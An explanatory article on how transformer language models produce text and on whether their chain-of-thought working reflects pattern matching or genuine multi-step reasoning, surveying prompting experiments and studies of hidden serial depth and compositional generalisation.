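# Pattern matching and multi-step reasoning in language models

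## How a language model produces text

A large language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and produces a continuation of it. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic train these models on enormous collections of text. The models answer questions, write programs and solve mathematical problems by adding to the text one small piece at a time. A model prompted to write out its working as well as the answer often solves problems that it gets wrong when it has to answer straight away. This working is called "chain of thought".

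Researchers disagree about what happens in such cases. Some hold that the model matches patterns, treating the parts of a new problem as interchangeable with parts of problems in its training text. Others hold that the written steps are a real computation, or multi-step reasoning in the strict sense, in which the model reaches the answer through intermediate results that each depend on earlier ones. A third group thinks the two descriptions differ only in degree. Much of the disagreement is about what a model can do between one piece of text and the next, and what it can do only by writing something down.

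### From text to scores

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. The design is compact enough that *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (2022) gives essentially complete pseudocode for it in about 50 lines.

A network computes with numbers, so a program first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed list called the vocabulary. *Phase Transitions in Large Language Models and the O(N) Model* (2025) uses the example "Hello world!", in which the tokens "Hello", "world" and "!" become 7592, 2088 and 999. These numbers are only labels, so in the next step, called embedding, the model looks up a vector for each one. Each vector is a list of perhaps several thousand numbers whose values come from training. The example prompt is now three vectors, together with information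 about their order.

A stack of layers then rewrites the vectors. Each layer has two main parts, and the first, attention, moves information between positions in the text. From the vector at each position the layer computes three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at one position with the keys at that position and at all earlier ones, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and uses the weights to average the values. For all positions at once, the formula is

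softmax(βQKᵀ)V

where Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values stacked into tables, β is a constant that scales the comparisons, and softmax is the function that makes the weights. After this step the vector at "!" no longer stands for exclamation marks in general. It carries information about an exclamation mark that follows "Hello world". Full attention is expensive on long texts, and the research organisation Epoch AI notes that recent open models replace many of these layers with cheaper kinds, one of which covers only a fixed window of recent tokens.

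The second part of the layer, the feed-forward block, works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a large table of learned numbers, applies a simple non-linear function and multiplies by another table. In mixture-of-experts models, each token passes through only a few selected blocks per layer. The layer adds the outputs of both parts to the vector it started from, and the next layer does the same with its own tables. According to Sebastian Raschka, who writes about model architectures, the small open model Nanbeige4.2-3B has 22 such layers. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* estimates that the most capable models have around 100.

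After the final layer, the model uses the vector at the last position, here "!", to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary. A single run from tokens to scores is called a forward pass.

### From scores to a token

Scores can be any numbers, positive or negative. Softmax turns them into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, the sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is a setting called "temperature". Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, "This", "I" and "Welcome", with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At T = 1 the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. They add up to 11.11, and dividing each by that total gives the probabilities in the third column.

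| Token | Score | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This | 2 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| I | 1 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.31 |
| Welcome | 0 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.19 |

The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to all three scores would leave every probability unchanged. Halving the temperature T doubles those differences, which makes the top-scoring token more probable. As T approaches zero, that token's probability approaches 1.

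The software around the model then either picks the most probable token or draws one at random according to the probabilities. With random drawing, the same prompt can produce different answers, so it can be useful to sample many answers and compare them.

### The loop

Each forward pass produces one token. The software appends that token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this until the model produces a token that marks the end. If the software draws "This" after "Hello world!", the next pass starts from "Hello world! This", and the probabilities of "I" and "Welcome" are discarded. An unlucky draw stays in the text and becomes part of the input to every later pass.

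Attention at each position covers only that position and the ones before it, so adding a token at the end doesn't change the results already computed for earlier tokens. Rather than recompute them for every new token, the software stores the earlier tokens' keys and values in the KV cache and runs only the new token through the layers. At each layer, the new token's query is compared with the stored keys to determine how much weight each stored value gets.

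Information in the cache can move forward along the text and then up through the layers, but not back down. The keys and values in the tenth layer, for example, are computed after nine layers of processing, however long the text is, and only the tenth layer reads them at later positions. The model therefore can't use the cache to carry on working privately between tokens. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) points out that a standard transformer's only route from its later layers back to its earlier ones is the text it writes.

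### A ceiling on hidden steps

A language model uses the same number of layers for an easy question as for a hard one. A forward pass does a vast amount of arithmetic in parallel, but it can do only a limited number of operations in sequence. Complexity theorists have used this limit to prove that a single pass cannot solve certain problems.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind calculated upper bounds on opaque serial depth, the longest chain of elementary operations between one readable token and the next. An elementary operation takes at most two numbers, so adding four numbers takes two rounds (two pairs, then the two subtotals), and adding n numbers takes about log₂ n rounds. For Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, the bound is 4,370 + 8 log₂ T steps, where T is the number of tokens in the text. At the model's maximum text length, the bound is 4,490 steps. For the largest Gemma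 3 model, with 27 billion parameters, it is 11,662. The true depth could be lower, since a more efficient arrangement of the same computation might take fewer steps. The bounds also don't show how much of the available depth a model uses.

Doubling the length of the text adds only eight steps to the small model's bound. Layers matter far more. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, use a slightly different set of elementary operations and give a rule of thumb for a standard transformer with L layers, vectors of length d and a text of S tokens:

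depth ≈ L · (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

The brackets mean rounding up. With 100 layers, vectors of 8,192 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens, this gives 100 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 8,600 steps. Doubling the text would add 100 steps, and doubling the layers would add 8,600. Sheffield and colleagues find that depth in open models has grown slowly in recent years, and that no open model that reasons in written text exceeds 17,000 on their measure.

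Some designs raise the limit on how many layers of computation a model can run before it produces a token. A looped transformer sends its vectors through the same layers more than once. Nanbeige4.2-3B runs its 22 layers twice, for an effective 44, and ByteDance's Ouro-Thinking 2.6B runs 48 layers four times, for an effective 192. Kahn (2026) reported in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* that OpenAI had built part of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in this way. Raschka thinks this is likely but considers it officially unconfirmed. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said only that the depth of the company's present models is "within a factor of two of GPT-4", which would also fit a model with more ordinary layers. The difference between looping and adding layers matters less here than the press coverage suggests because,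 as Raschka observes, both add hidden computation in the same way. A model that loops two or four times still has a limit on how much it can compute before each token.

Latent reasoning is a bigger departure because it keeps intermediate results inside the model. Meta's experimental COCONUT feeds the final vector directly back into the first layer without producing a token in between. The hidden depth is then the depth of one pass multiplied by the number of these steps, so it can grow very large.

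Text-diffusion models are harder to classify because they revise many tokens together over several rounds. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) examines one that usually takes 12 to 16 rounds and at most 48. Its hidden depth is about 1.1 times that of a comparable Gemma 4 model if the drafts between rounds count as readable text; otherwise, the figure grows roughly in proportion to the number of rounds.

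### What written tokens can carry

In an ordinary transformer, the limit on dependent operations applies to each token, not to the whole answer. A model that writes a thousand tokens runs a thousand forward passes, and each pass after the first takes the earlier tokens as input. If one of those tokens is the result of a sub-problem, later passes can start from it at the bottom layer and use the full stack of layers to build on it. The total chain of dependent operations can therefore become very long, but as Sheffield and colleagues note, the hidden stretch is still only as long as a single forward pass.

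Each token a model writes carries little information from one pass to the next. A choice from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens conveys at most about 17 bits, whereas the vector from which the model computed that choice holds thousands of numbers. But a model can write as many tokens as its maximum length allows, and it can write a number such as 408 without losing any information. The architecture therefore allows a model to use its written steps as intermediate results, and an ordinary transformer has no other way to compute the answer to a problem that needs more dependent steps than one pass contains. This does not show that models do use their written steps this way.

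### What training rewards

In the main phase of training, the model receives real text and, at each position, assigns a probability to every possible next token. The penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. In the three-word example at T = 1, the penalty is 0.41 if the next token was "This" and 2.41 if it was "Welcome". An algorithm then adjusts all the model's parameters, the learned numbers in its tables, slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over a very large amount of text.

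"Predict the next token" describes what training rewards and the form of the output, but not how the network computes its probabilities. If the training text contains many lines like "23 + 58 = 81", a network could get a low penalty by memorizing the sums, by adding digits and carrying, or by combining rules of thumb. The penalty on those sums alone would not show which method it used.

A table of sums quickly becomes too large to store. There are 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, but about 8 × 10¹⁹ pairs of ten-digit numbers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cap circuit size in their definition of depth for a similar reason, since a shallow circuit of unlimited size could compute any function from a table of answers. A network of realistic size that added ten-digit numbers reliably would need something more general than a table. The remark that a model "only predicts the next token" would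 be equally true of a network that memorised answers and one that calculated them, so it doesn't establish which a model does.

A model that has had only this first phase of training is a base model, and it continues whatever text it gets. Given a question, it may well write a list of further questions. Developers make an instruction-tuned model by training a base model further on examples of requests with good responses, and often on human judgements of which response is better. A reasoning model has had another round of training, mostly by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model writes a long chain of thought, and the reward depends on whether the final answer is right. All three kinds run the same forward pass in the same loop, but their parameter values differ, and so does the text they tend to produce. In the newest models, the written steps may not be optional.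 The developer Simon Willison found that GPT-6 Astra offers reasoning levels from "low" to "max" and does not support "none".

### The question in dispute

A shop receives 17 trays of 24 eggs, and 39 of the eggs arrive cracked. How many are whole?

If a user asks a model for only the value of 17 × 24 − 39, and 369 is a single token in the vocabulary, the model has to do both the multiplication and the subtraction in one pass through its layers. If the user asks for the working too, the model might write 17 × 20 = 340, then 17 × 4 = 68, then 340 + 68 = 408, then 408 − 39 = 369. By the time it produces 369, the numbers 408 and 39 are already in its input, so it only has to do one subtraction.

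Both sides agree on these mechanics but dispute how the model gets from one line of a worked solution to the next. It may perform the operations on the particular numbers in the problem, or it may continue a familiar kind of text, since its training data are full of worked solutions with the same structure but different numbers. If the lines are also correct for numbers that never appeared together in training, it is unclear how much the two explanations still differ.

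## Prompts that ask for steps, and what they change

Researchers can easily measure whether written steps help by running the same model on the same questions twice, once with a prompt that gets only answers and once with a prompt that gets written steps, and counting the correct answers in each run. The model's parameters are the same in both runs, so any difference comes from the text. On questions like the egg problem, the difference has often been very large, and any account of what models do has to explain it.

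### Before "chain of thought" had a name

Users of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, usually got it to perform a task by few-shot prompting, which meant writing out a few solved examples, adding the new question and letting the model continue. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, found that "zero-shot" prompts, which contain no examples, could do significantly better than few-shot ones. This would be odd if the model learned the task from the examples. They suggested that the examples in such cases only help to locate a task that the model already learned in training. One of their prompts, "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps", got the model to show its working on a simple arithmetic problem, but they didn't measure the prompt's effect across a range of tasks.

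Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, mostly relied on training. They noticed that models that could write realistic text, or even a computer program, in one go still struggled to add long integers or work out what a program would do. So they trained transformers to write intermediate results into a "scratchpad" before the final result. To predict a program's output, for example, a model would first predict the intermediate results line by line. Performance improved dramatically on tasks from long addition to running arbitrary programs. The source of the procedure is clear in this case, since the researchers trained the models to use it.

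The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes scratchpads from chains of thought. It describes a scratchpad as working memory that stores results for reuse, whereas in a chain of thought the intermediate values merely appear one after another. In an ordinary transformer this is a difference in layout, because later passes read both in the same way. The survey also points out that a scratchpad does not check that each step follows from the one before, which is a more serious limitation.

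### Worked examples in the prompt

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, put worked solutions in the prompt instead of using extra training. They wrote eight example problems with short solutions in plain English, and compared this prompt with one that gave only the answers. In one example, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three balls each. The comparison prompt gives only the answer, 11, while the other also shows that two cans of three make 6 and that 5 + 6 = 11.

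The test question in their illustration is about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. After examples that gave only the answers, the model answered 27. After examples that also showed the steps, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

The hardest test in "Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" was GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems that take several steps. PaLM 540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, solved 17.9% of them when the examples in its prompt gave only the answers, and 56.9% when the examples also showed the steps. The previous best result was 55%, from a version of GPT-3 that had extra training on such problems and a second model to check its solutions. A version of GPT-3 without that extra training improved from 15.6% to 46.9% when its examples showed the steps.

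Smaller models did not improve. The 8-billion-parameter version of PaLM fell from 4.9% to 4.1%, and Wei and colleagues describe the steps that small models wrote as fluent but illogical. They put the threshold for gains at around 100 billion parameters, but Mistral-7B, a 2023 model with about 7 billion, later rose from 9.9% to 17.5% on GSM8K when researchers simply asked it for steps. Size was evidently a proxy for other things, such as the quality of the training.

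The gain also depended on how many steps a problem takes. PaLM 540B scored 94.1% on single-operation problems with or without written steps, but on MultiArith, a set of problems with several operations, writing out the steps raised its score from 42.2% to 94.7%. A likely reason is that training had not produced parameters that reliably chain small sums together inside a single forward pass. The ceiling on hidden steps can't be the full explanation, because these problems take only two or three small sums, and the upper bounds on a forward pass allow thousands of sequential operations.

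Wei and colleagues also read the working in 50 correct GSM8K answers from LaMDA 137B, another Google model, and found the logic sound in all but one or two (the main text and the appendix give different counts). In one exception, the problem was to find how many of 36 penguins are left outside after a third go swimming and another third go inside to eat. The model worked out that each group has 12 penguins and gave 12 as its answer, which happens to be right, without subtracting the two groups from 36. Of 50 wrong answers, 46% had working that was nearly correct, with a slip in arithmetic or one step missing.

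### Dots, and working after the answer

A chain of thought changes several things at once. The model runs more forward passes before it answers. The text contains more words about the problem, which might help the model draw on relevant knowledge. It also contains intermediate results that later passes can use. Wei and colleagues ran controls to separate these effects.

In one control, the examples replaced the working with a row of dots, one for each character of the equation that solves the problem. This gives the model extra forward passes, but it writes nothing useful during them. In another, the examples gave the answer first and the working afterwards. The prompt still contains worked solutions, but the model answers the new question before writing any working.

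The figures below are percentages of correct answers for LaMDA 137B. The "last letters" task is to join the last letter of each word in a two-word name ("Amy Brown" gives "yn"). The "coin" task is to work out whether a coin is still heads up after each person flips it or leaves it alone.

| Examples in the prompt | GSM8K | Last letters | Coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answers | 6.5 | 5.8 | 49.0 |
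| Working, then answer | 14.3 | 77.5 | 99.6 |
| Dots, then answer | 6.4 | 7.2 | 50.7 |
| Answer, then working | 6.1 | 0.0 | 50.2 |

LaMDA was poor at GSM8K under any prompt, so the other two columns are more informative. Prompts with dots, or with the working after the answer, did little better than prompts with bare answers, and on last letters the late working did worse. These models needed the content of the steps in the text before the answer. None of them had been trained to use dots, though, so a differently trained model might be able to use such filler tokens. The results are also averages, so they don't show whether the steps in a given solution produced its answer.

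In another control, the model was prompted to write only an equation before the answer. This helped on easier problems but not on GSM8K, where LaMDA scored 5.4%. In one problem, a ping-pong player scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes and 25% more in the next 20. When prompted for only an equation, the model wrote 4 + 20 × 0.25, confusing minutes with points. When it wrote its reasoning in sentences, it worked out that the player scored 4 × 1.25 = 5 points in the second period, for a total of 9. Written steps help partly because they let the model turn a story into arithmetic one piece at a time.

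### One sentence instead of eight examples

A few months later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, got much of the same effect without any examples. They started the model's answer with "Let's think step by step" and let it continue. Then they added the resulting text to the prompt, followed by a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and ran the model again to get a number they could mark.

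Text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, solved 17.7% of the MultiArith problems without this sentence and 78.7% with it. On GSM8K, adding the sentence raised its score from 10.4% to 40.7%. On MultiArith, the model scored only 33.8% when the prompt instead gave eight examples with answers but no working, and 93.0% when the examples included the working.

Kojima and colleagues compared 16 opening phrases on MultiArith. Some of the results:

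| Opening phrase | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Let's think step by step. | 78.7 |
| First, | 77.3 |
| Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps. | 72.2 |
| Let's think | 57.5 |
| The answer is after the proof. | 45.7 |
| Don't think. Just feel. | 18.8 |
| (no phrase) | 17.7 |
| Abrakadabra! | 15.5 |
| It's a beautiful day. | 13.1 |

The third phrase comes from Reynolds and McDonell. I think the second is the most revealing, because "First," is hardly an instruction.

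 Worked solutions often begin with that word, and a model that starts with it tends to carry on with one.

Some of the gains in this line of work come from how answers are marked. On the coin task, which has yes-or-no questions, text-davinci-002 scored 12.8% without the step phrase, far below the 50% expected from guessing. When Kojima and colleagues changed only the phrase that prompts for the final answer, the score rose to 53.8%. The low score probably reflects replies that didn't fit the expected format. Adding the step phrase brought the score to 91.4% or 87.8%, depending on the answer phrase, so it did help, but by much less than the 12.8% baseline suggests. On StrategyQA, a set of commonsense questions, adding the step phrase raised the score from 12.7% to 54.8% with one answer phrase and lowered it slightly with the other. The arithmetic gains remain with either answer phrase.

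### Do worked examples teach?

If a model learns how to reason from the examples in its prompt, bad reasoning in those examples should ruin the model's own reasoning. Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) tested this on text-davinci-002 in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*. In one of their examples, Leah has 32 chocolates and her sister has 42, and the problem is to find how many remain after they eat 35. The valid solution is 32 + 42 = 74 and 74 − 35 = 39. In the invalid solution, the sister has 42 − 32 = 10 more than Leah, 10 + 35 = 45, and 45 − 6 = 39 pieces are left. The final answer is still correct, although the 6 doesn't follow from anything in the problem.

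They also scrambled the order of valid steps, or replaced them with steps from another problem, so that the question about chocolates came with a solution about the length of Patricia's hair.

| Examples in the prompt | GSM8K accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Bare answers | 15.4 |
| Valid steps | 48.5 |
| Invalid steps | 39.5 |
| Steps in scrambled order | 23.1 |
| Steps about another problem | 11.0 |

Wang and colleagues say that examples with invalid steps keep 80 to 90% of the performance, measured as a share of the total score. They keep about 73% of the improvement over bare answers (24.1 of 33.1 points). The model didn't copy the bad logic. When it reached the right answer after invalid examples, its own steps were nearly always valid. But it did copy the general shape of the examples. After examples with irrelevant steps, 15 of the 20 solutions that the researchers read were irrelevant too.

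This counts against the view that the model simply continues the pattern in its prompt, since that pattern was one of invalid steps. It is consistent with the view that the model continues patterns from its training data, where solutions to word problems mostly make sense. Wang and colleagues conclude that the ability came largely from earlier training and that the examples mainly set a format. They also worry that a model that writes valid steps after being shown invalid ones may be ignoring its prompt and relying on what it learned in training.

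The experiment doesn't show which part of the training was responsible. Text-davinci-002 had been through instruction training. In preliminary tests, the original GPT-3, which had not, gained little from worked examples.

### Steps that nobody asked for

Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Without Prompting*, tested base models without a prompt asking for steps. They entered only the question, with "Q:" before it and "A:" after it. Normally the software would pick the most probable first token and continue from there. They instead generated a separate response from each of the ten most probable first tokens, always adding the most probable next token.

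In one question, a man buys 16 glasses at $5 each, except that every second one costs 60% of that. PaLM-2 Large was given the same prompt each time, and only the choice of first token in its answer was varied. Starting from the top-ranked token, it incorrectly answered $60. Starting from the tenth, it wrote that 16 glasses would cost $80, took off 40% of the price of eight of them, and reached the correct answer of $64.

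To choose among the ten answers without knowing the right one, Wang and Zhou used a measure of confidence:

Δ = average of (p₁ − p₂) over the tokens of the final answer

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the two most probable tokens at each position. Δ was 0.029 for the answer $60, which came without working, and 0.994 for the $64 at the end of the working. In the first 100 GSM8K questions, 88% of the most confident answers came with working.

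Wang and Zhou had PaLM-2 Large start ten answers to each question with different first tokens, then used the model's confidence in each final answer to choose among them. This raised its score on GSM8K from 34.8% to 63.2%, close to the 67.8% of the instruction-tuned version of the same model. Having ten attempts explains only part of the gain. Drawing ten ordinary samples and taking the most common answer reached only 40.6%, because nearly all the samples opened with a direct answer. The base model could already write correct solutions to many of these problems, but it gave a higher probability to openings that led straight to a number. Wang and Zhou suspect that this is because most questions in the training text are simple.

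The method helped much less on artificial tasks. With two possible coin flips, accuracy rose from 70% to 94%, but with three it rose only from 53% to 57%, and with four from 48% to 55%. The model often lost track of the coin partway through. In arithmetic with several operations, it tended to calculate from left to right regardless of the proper order. Correct working was easy to find when a problem needed one or two steps, but hard to find when it needed three or more.

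Wang and Zhou think that worked examples do teach the model on tasks like these, and that it mostly imitates the format it is given. Wei and colleagues had said much the same of their last-letters and coin tasks, where the examples contain a perfect solution and the model only has to repeat it with new names. Even so, PaLM 540B could extend the procedure somewhat. After examples with two-word names, it got 94.8% of three-word names and 63.0% of four-word names right. For school arithmetic, then, prompts mostly elicit a method the model already has, while for rare or invented procedures they supply a good part of the method.

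### Where steps help and where they don't

In a meta-analysis of more than 100 studies, Sprague and colleagues (2024) found that chain of thought brought large gains mainly on mathematical, logical and symbolic problems, and much smaller gains elsewhere. They concluded that users could save computation by asking for steps selectively.

Worked examples had mixed effects in early tests on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. They raised PaLM 540B's score from 78.1% to 79.9% but lowered GPT-3's from 79.5% to 73.5%. One question is about where a well-used toy car is likely to be. In the experiments of Kojima and colleagues, the model reasoned that a toy car is likely to be in a child's room and a child's room is likely to be in a house, so the answer is "house". The correct answer on the test was "child's room". The model's reasoning is hard to fault, but it led away from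 the obvious answer. The question has no intermediate result worth writing down, unlike the egg problem.

Asking for steps can also make a model's answers worse. In *Mind Your Step*, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested models on tasks from cognitive psychology on which people do worse when they deliberate. Chain of thought also lowered the accuracy of leading models on some of these tasks, sometimes by a lot.

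### Models that write steps anyway

A prompt that asks for steps can only help a model that wouldn't otherwise write them. As developers trained models on more worked solutions, these prompts made less difference. In tests by Wang and colleagues, Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM trained on chains of thought, performed about as well whichever way they damaged the examples. Reasoning models write out long reasoning by default, and Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) reported that telling them to think step by step adds little. GPT-6 Astra has no setting that turns reasoning off, so users can't get the immediate answer that the early experiments used as their baseline.

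Users can still change how much reasoning the model does, but more isn't always better. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked nine reasoning models 400 questions about population statistics, such as the share of Americans who had smoked at least 100 cigarettes. They ran each model at low, medium and high effort. Across the nine models, error showed no significant trend with effort, though individual models varied. GPT-5.2's median error fell from 70.6% at low effort to 39.0% at medium, while Claude Opus 4.5's stayed at about 23% throughout. The study varied an effort setting, so it provides no direct evidence about step prompts, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. But the result fits the earlier pattern, because no amount of reasoning will recover a survey result that the model doesn't have.

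Reasoning models can waste a great deal of text on easy questions. Michael Saxon, then a graduate student at the University of California, Santa Barbara, told IEEE Spectrum in 2025 that these models tend to treat every question as a complicated problem. In his group's tests, they used far more tokens than conventional models to reach correct answers on deliberately easy tasks, and sometimes did worse. Having the model estimate how many tokens it would need, then updating it on how many it had left, was highly effective.

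### What the prompt contributes

The effect of prompts makes it hard to say what a given model can do. PaLM 540B appears unable to solve school word problems when prompted with bare examples, but it solves more than half of them when prompted with worked examples. Wei and colleagues concluded that standard prompting gives only a lower bound on a model's capabilities. Their own prompts presumably gave only a lower bound too. When three of them tried to write a chain-of-thought prompt for reversing a list of five items, two failed despite their best efforts, and the third wrote one that let the model solve the task perfectly. The team might have concluded that the model couldn't reverse a list if the third hadn't tried.

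Successes need the same caution, because the person who writes the prompt may have solved part of the problem. IEEE Spectrum describes a test from the Allen Institute for AI in which someone picks up a closed packet of chips without knowing that the chips have gone mouldy. Models were good at saying what the person knew, but bad at predicting what the person would do. They improved significantly when the researchers told them to consider the person's awareness. The improvement is real, but recognising that awareness matters is a large part of the problem, and the researchers did that part for the models.

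Qiu and colleagues (2024) proved that a single transformer with fixed parameters can compute any computable function, given a suitable prompt. The prompt acts like a program, and the transformer acts like a general-purpose computer that runs it. The transformer carries out long computations in the text it writes.

We can learn little about PaLM or GPT-6 Astra from the proof. It shows that suitable parameter values exist, but gives no reason to think that training on human text finds them. Real models also have a maximum text length, and some computable functions need more steps than any fixed limit allows. If a trained model did work this way, its success on a task would show that it can follow a program, but whoever wrote the program would deserve the credit for the method.

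It therefore matters how much of the solution a prompt contains. A worked example of the last-letters task contains nearly all of it. "Let's think step by step" contains nothing about chocolates or glasses, and a different first token contains even less, so the model's method in those cases must come from its parameters. Those experiments don't show whether the model learned a general procedure or a very large stock of solution patterns that happen to fit.

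## The case that models match patterns

"Pattern matching" can mean anything from copying a stored answer to filling in templates so flexible that few people would call it copying. Researchers who say that language models match patterns mostly mean something in between. The claim gets harder to test the further it moves from plain copying, so this section starts with copying.

### Literal lookup

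Before neural networks took over, the standard language model was the n-gram model, which predicts by counting. A 5-gram model takes the last four tokens of a text, finds every place where they occur in a large corpus, and counts what comes next:

P(w) = (times w follows the four tokens) / (times the four tokens occur)

In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) removed the fixed length. Their program finds the longest passage at the end of the prompt that also occurs in the corpus, and counts what follows it there. It has no layers and no learned parameters.

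Liu and colleagues gave the program a corpus of 360 billion tokens, after removing documents that overlapped heavily with the test texts so that it couldn't simply look up the answers. On human-written text, the program assigned the correct next token a probability above 50% in 47% of cases, compared with 29% for a 5-gram model. The program's figure rose to more than 75% when the matching passage was at least 15 tokens long.

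Many of these hits are unexciting. The program was good at finishing long words such as "hippopotamus" and stock phrases such as "born in", but bad at predicting the first token of a name, which usually requires knowing a fact. When the researchers let it help a neural model write new text, it sometimes proposed irrelevant tokens that made the model digress.

So a system can predict many next tokens correctly without anything that resembles reasoning. But lookup fails on the egg problem unless the corpus contains "17 × 24 − 39 =". Otherwise the program falls back on a shorter ending, perhaps "39 =", and returns whatever number tends to follow it, so the 17 and the 24 don't affect the answer.

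### Swapping equivalent parts

A learner could do much better by noticing which parts of a problem are interchangeable. Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) formalize this idea in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*. They call two fragments functionally equivalent if both appear in at least k of the same contexts in the training data and swapping one for the other doesn't change the answer in any of them. They define pattern matching as getting from a familiar input to a new one by swapping equivalent fragments.

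Their main example is a "two-hop" task:

t = f₂(f₁(x₁, x₂), x₃)

The function f₁ combines the first two inputs into an intermediate result, and f₂ combines that result with the third input. The learner sees only the inputs and the final answer t. The egg problem has this form, with multiplication as f₁, subtraction as f₂ and 408 as the intermediate result.

Imagine a learner that knows no arithmetic, so that every number is a meaningless symbol to it. Its training data consist of four lines:

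| x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 34 | 8 | 400 |
| 17 | 24 | 8 | 400 |
| 12 | 34 | 39 | 369 |
| 6 | 68 | 100 | 308 |

The learner's new input is 17, 24, 39. In the first two lines, the pairs "12, 34" and "17, 24" appear with the same third number and lead to the same answer. With k = 1, that is enough for the learner to treat them as equivalent. The third line gives 369 for 12, 34, 39, so the learner swaps the pairs and correctly answers 369. It does this without multiplying or subtracting, and 408, the product of each pair, doesn't appear in its data.

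For the input 6, 68, 39, the correct answer is again 369, because 6 × 68 is also 408. But the only line with 6 and 68 has 100 as its third number, and no other line has 100 in that position. Nothing in the data shows that this pair is interchangeable with the other two, so a learner that relies on swaps can only guess. One extra line, with 6, 68, 8 leading to 400, would fix this.

Chang and colleagues define a substitution graph, in which every possible input is a point and two points are connected if they differ by a swap that the data support. A dataset's coverage is the set of inputs connected to a training example by some chain of swaps. In the example above, the coverage contains only five inputs: the four training lines and the input 17, 24, 39.

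Coverage depends only on the data and k, so before testing a model, researchers can work out which new inputs a pattern matcher could get right. This is much better than calling a success or failure pattern matching after seeing it.

### How small models behave on these tasks

To test whether real networks behave like this, Chang and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style transformers from scratch on two-hop tasks with 50 symbols. They filled in the tables for f₁ and f₂ at random, which left the models no other regularities to exploit, such as the fact that 17 × 24 equals 24 × 17.

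With 10,000 training examples, accuracy on new inputs rose with the number of shared contexts supporting the necessary swap. The model got well-supported inputs right early in training, but it was still less accurate on those with little support after 50,000 passes through the data. One shared context is weak evidence in this setting, because two unrelated pairs will agree by accident about one time in 50. Outside coverage, accuracy stayed at chance, about one in 50, however long training continued. I put less weight on that result than on the link between accuracy and evidence inside coverage, because no learner could predict an entry it has never seen in a random table.

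The researchers also found that when two pairs of inputs had the same intermediate result, the model's internal vectors for them clustered together, and more tightly where the evidence was stronger. Pattern matching in this sense is less shallow than it sounds, because the models had formed something that plays the role of 408 although nobody had ever shown them an intermediate result.

It does need a lot of data. Chang and colleagues proved that, for n symbols, the number of examples needed to cover all the relevant combinations in the two-hop task grows roughly as nᶜ, where

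c = 2.5 − 0.5/k

In the experiments, the exponent c was 2.26, so doubling the number of symbols multiplies the necessary data by about 4.8. With three hops, c was 2.58, so the factor was about 6. Increasing the parameter count from 68 million to 1.5 billion did not change these exponents.

Training models to write the intermediate results before the answer helped. The exponent for three hops fell to 1.76, a factor of about 3.4 per doubling, and tasks with two, three and five hops had nearly the same exponent. The four-line table shows why. If the last line gave "408, 308" instead of only 308, the learner would see directly that 6 and 68 lead to 408, and wouldn't need another line with a shared context.

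Pattern matching offers a good explanation of the results on prompting. A long problem as a whole may resemble nothing in the training data, even though each of its steps resembles many examples there. Writing out the steps replaces one rare pattern with several common ones. That would also explain why PaLM 540B needed written steps only for arithmetic problems with several operations.

### When one input matters twice

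Written steps didn't solve a problem that Chang and colleagues call path ambiguity, which arises when the same input affects the answer by more than one route. In 17 × 24 − 39 + 24, for example, the input 24 is used twice. Replacing 17 and 24 with 12 and 34 still gives a product of 408, but the last step then adds 34 instead of 24, so the answer changes from 393 to 403. A learner can therefore only swap pairs that share the same second number, and it has to learn a separate version of "408" for each second number.

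The small models did roughly that. They generalised fully on the ordinary two-hop task once they had about 20,000 examples. When x₂ also fed directly into the second function, they failed even with 50,000 of the roughly 61,000 possible combinations. One model reached 96% accuracy after extremely long training, but its vectors still clustered by the intermediate result together with x₂, rather than by the intermediate result alone. Training with written steps raised accuracy on this version, but not to 100% under the conditions in which the models fully solved the ordinary task.

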